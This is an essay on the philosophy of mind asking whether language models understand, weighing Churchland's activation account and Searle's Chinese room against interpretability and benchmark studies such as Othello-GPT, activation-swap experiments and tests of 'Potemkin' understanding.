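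## If the right activations are enough, does a language model understand?

A language model can answer a student's questions about why the Moon has phases, what a Moon that shone by its own light would look like, and why Venus has phases too. It does this using only units, weights and activations. If explanatory understanding consists in activation patterns in a suitably trained network, a machine with the right patterns should understand the phases of the Moon as well as the student does.

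Churchland took his model from an artificial neural network that sorted sonar echoes. When critics asked what two people with different brains have in common, he answered that their activation spaces have the same layout. A computer could have that layout too, which makes it hard to insist that only patterns in living neurons count. A defender of the activation account must therefore either accept that some machines understand or say what their patterns lack.

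Matthew Brown, a philosopher who wrote his dissertation under Churchland, accepts the first option, at least on Churchland's behalf. On the Blog of the APA, he argues that Churchland originally developed his ideas for artificial networks, so they apply to such networks even if brains work differently. Today's models have a different design from the networks of 1986, but they still consist of layers of units joined by weights, and Brown thinks the differences matter little to the philosophy. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of activation patterns, and the activation space is the model of the world. This would answer the common objections that language models can't reason because reasoning follows logical rules, and can't know anything because they have no model of the world.

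Brown cautions that Churchland's networks usually took in images or sounds, while a language model learns mainly from text. Its knowledge of the world is second-hand and comes through language, which Churchland thought was a poor way to represent things. A model that has read ten thousand explanations of the Moon's phases may never have processed a picture of a half-lit ball. It has probably also read many people who wrongly attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow. Still, most of what anybody knows about atoms or the Roman Empire is second-hand too, and many newer models learn from pictures as well as text.

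### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that no program could understand is older than Churchland's theory. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters that the rules specify. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. They might ask why the Moon has phases and get an excellent answer, but Searle wouldn't know that anyone had mentioned the Moon. A computer following the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand either.

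Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

In January 1990, *Scientific American* printed a version of Searle's argument with numbered premises, alongside a reply from Paul and Patricia Churchland. They answered with an argument of the same form that somebody might have made against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

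| | Searle | The Churchlands' parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs only manipulate symbols by their form | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise 2 | Minds have contents, so thoughts are about things | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough for content | Forces by themselves aren't enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Running a program isn't enough for a mind | Electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light |

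The critic could support his third premise about light by waving a magnet in a dark room and pointing out that the room stays dark. But Maxwell was right, because a magnet waved three times a second does produce electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because those waves are very weak and about 100,000 kilometres long. To produce red light, the magnet would have to move back and forth about 430 trillion times a second. The critic's premise seemed obvious only because he didn't know what light was. The Churchlands thought Searle's third premise seemed obvious only because people didn't know what understanding was.

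The comparison with speed fits language models rather well. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and uses each one once for every word it produces. If Searle did one multiplication a second without sleeping, he would need over 3,000 years per word. If he noticed no understanding in himself after a few hours, that wouldn't tell us much about whether the model understands.

Searle replied that the cases differ because light is an effect of physical forces, whereas a program is defined without mentioning any physical powers. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. This is a fair distinction, but it leaves open whether simulated understanding would be real understanding. Simulating an addition does give you the sum, and on the ability accounts of understanding, explaining the phases of the Moon is more like addition than like a storm.

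The Churchlands' reply removes a reason to believe that machines can't understand, but gives no reason to believe that any machine does. They doubted that a conventional program, which follows rules one at a time, would succeed, and had more hope for networks that work in parallel. Searle extended his argument to such networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people acting as the units, none of whom understands Chinese. The Churchlands answered that no single neuron understands English. They also estimated that matching a brain this way would take the populations of more than 10,000 Earths.

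### Bridges, boards and sums

Searle's argument would apply to any program, whatever happened inside it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that what happens inside matters. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what is connected.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. The main evidence cited for it is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to both words and pictures but reached its highest levels only for that bridge. In another study, a feature for eyes was active for the word for eyes in several languages, for the colon in a typed smiley face, and for lines of computer code that draw eyes.

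State-of-the-world understanding connects separate things into facts. When the bridge feature is active, later weights can activate features for San Francisco and the year 1937, although neither was in the input. Churchland's vector completion works in much the same way. When only a mouse's tail is in view, the network fills in its feet.

A model may also have to track facts that change as it works. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so an old move doesn't tell you what colour a square is now. The model never saw a board or the rules. It still almost always gave legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. About a quarter of all possible games begin with that opening. Probes could read the colour of each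 square from the activations with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model chose moves that were legal only on that board.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of it is the network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They argue that the network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it replaced thousands of memorised sums with one correct method and could then do sums it had never seen.

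This last claim goes too far. Someone who understands clock addition can work out what would happen on a 12-hour clock, but this network can only handle a clock with 113 hours. It also can't explain why its method works. Its rule unifies its cases, which is an important part of understanding but not all of it, since a child can carry the 1 correctly for years before she understands why that works.

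Beckmann and Queloz accept a related limit. The network's rule is fixed once training ends, and they doubt that language models are as good at finding a new rule on the spot. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which you infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. That evidence is already weaker, because later models do far better on the original puzzles.

### A committee with no chair

The difference between models and people that Beckmann and Queloz emphasise most is that a model usually has many mechanisms for the same task, some good and some crude, and runs them all at once. This difference would remain even if models solved every puzzle. When a Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway favours sports in general, while another goes from the name to basketball. The mechanisms rarely interact, and the answer comes from adding up their effects.

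A model's crude mechanisms sometimes determine its answer. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether a syllogism is valid regardless of its subject, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. People make this mistake too. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. So when a person answers many questions well, we have some reason to trust her on the next one, whereas a model that answers the same questions well may have used a different shortcut for each.

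### What a model can put into words

If the mechanisms in a model work in isolation, no single pattern could be what it grasps when it answers questions about the Moon. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that many of the mechanisms do share something. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for activations that a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in activation space makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts so that each direction would reflect a general readiness to use the word. They call activations built from a few of these directions the J-space. Only about 25 of the directions are clearly active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the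 model's activations.

One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time across 50 questions with a hidden step like this.

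They then tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activations. For 90 questions, they used a separate method to find the activation pattern for each hidden step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger outside part did so 28% of the time, and 6% of the time when the researchers also stopped this swap from affecting the J-space.

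The model could also use a single direction to answer several questions. In one of the better cases, after a swap from France to China, it gave the capital, language and continent of China. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength.

In another experiment, the model read passages in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model now answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions, the model's accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and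 answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped less if it could write out its working, much as a person can do a longer sum on paper than in her head.

The activation account needs a physical difference between using information in one practised way and having it available for new questions, and these results supply one. Before the lesson, the student could repeat the sentence about the Moon's phases but could do little else with it. Afterwards, the same idea helped her answer questions about Venus and an imaginary glowing Moon. If a swap changed a model's answers to all three questions in the way a particular theory of the phases predicts, that would be good evidence that the answers depended on one pattern.

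It wouldn't show the whole explanation, though. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their method yields a list of words. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show how the model connects them. A list containing "pole", "shadow" and "cause" would be the same whether the pole caused the shadow or the shadow caused the pole. They suspect the model's activations have further structure that their method can't detect. They also couldn't make sense of some lists, and they can't predict which new tasks will depend on the J-space.

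The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain version of this theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the research was still changing while they discussed it with a member of the team, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has everything the theory requires. For instance, the brain's workspace sends signals back and forth, while the model's passes information forward through the layers. They also take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says the same. A sleeping astronomer understands the phases of the Moon without being conscious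 of them, so even a firm answer about consciousness might not settle whether a model understands.

### Models that can define a rhyme scheme and can't rhyme

The language model GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It was then asked whether the word rhymed, and it answered that it didn't.

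In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to say whether something was an example, to write an example, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit.

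The models failed about 40% of the time at both writing and editing examples. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. News reports sometimes gave this failure rate as 55%, misreading the researchers' average score of 0.55. The researchers had doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time on these yes-or-no questions, would score 1.

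They argue that we test people with definitions and exam questions because people misunderstand in limited and familiar ways. A person who can explain ABAB in her own words can nearly always complete the poem, so a teacher needn't check. If models fail in other ways, a high mark on the same exam is much weaker evidence that they understand. People can also answer correctly without understanding, as the student with the memorised sentence did, though she would probably have got stuck as soon as her teacher asked for different words.

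The orbits of planets provide a similar case, but with a network that used no language. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the next position of planets in simulated solar systems. It became extremely accurate, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. Newton's law explains such orbits by a single force:

force = G × mass of the Sun × mass of the planet ÷ distance²

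where G is a constant. The law says, for example, that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got complicated formulas that made no physical sense, and a different one for different samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law when they gave it predictions from a method that had the right information about the planets.

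This was one case of a general test. The researchers adapted a trained network to many small sets of made-up data, each consistent with the same theory of how a world works, and checked its predictions for new cases. If the network had learned the theory, its predictions should follow it. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal. This doesn't contradict the evidence that Othello-GPT represents every square, but it suggests that the network may not use the full board when learning something new.

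The researchers also gave three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of the forces and asked them to predict the others. The models did no better at following Newton's law, although all three can state it.

All of these models are now well behind the best ones. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models for examples, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before. The three that Vafa and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025. Gurnee and colleagues studied later models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, but for a different purpose. The 40% failure rate therefore can't be assumed to describe current models. The results do show that a model can give a correct definition or make an accurate prediction without having the abilities we would expect to go with it.

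### Does behaviour decide after all?

A defender of the activation account can say that these models failed because they had the wrong patterns. The orbit network had excellent prototypes of orbits and could complete a new one from its beginning, but it had nothing that unified them, so it fails one of Churchland's own standards. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it concedes that completing a pattern, however well, isn't enough to explain anything.

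For the rhymes, the defender could say that the activations behind the definition of ABAB weren't the ones that produced the missing word. Researchers could check this by finding the activations for ABAB while a model is defining it and replacing them with those for AABB, in which neighbouring lines rhyme. They would then make the same change while the model completes a poem. If the definition changes but the rhymes don't, the model uses two separate mechanisms for what a person who understands does with one idea.

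But the defender has to explain why one shared pattern is the right kind and two separate ones are the wrong kind. The obvious answer is that people with the shared pattern can define the scheme, recognise it and use it. If so, the standard is behaviour, and the activations count as understanding only because of what they enable a person or a model to do.

I think the defender should accept this for the general question of which patterns matter, because an activation pattern doesn't come with a label. That doesn't mean behaviour settles every case. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions about the Moon correctly. It may have memorised the answers during training or worked them out from the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The answers are the same either way, but swaps could show whether they depend on a common representation or on a hundred separate memories.

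Asking enough new questions would also distinguish the two possibilities, so a supporter of the ability view can say that examining the activations only saves time. To separate the views completely, we need a machine that would answer any question correctly without a common representation behind its answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table of all possible conversations. On a pure ability view, this machine understands the phases of the Moon, but on the activation account it doesn't, because it uses separate entries where a person would use a common representation.

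Most people share the second intuition, which counts in favour of the activation account. But a table covering every conversation of ten questions, with a thousand possibilities for each question, would need 10³⁰ entries, over a hundred times the number of atoms in a human body, so no real model can work that way. If a model keeps giving good answers to questions unlike any in its training, something inside it must connect those answers, even if nobody has yet found out what.
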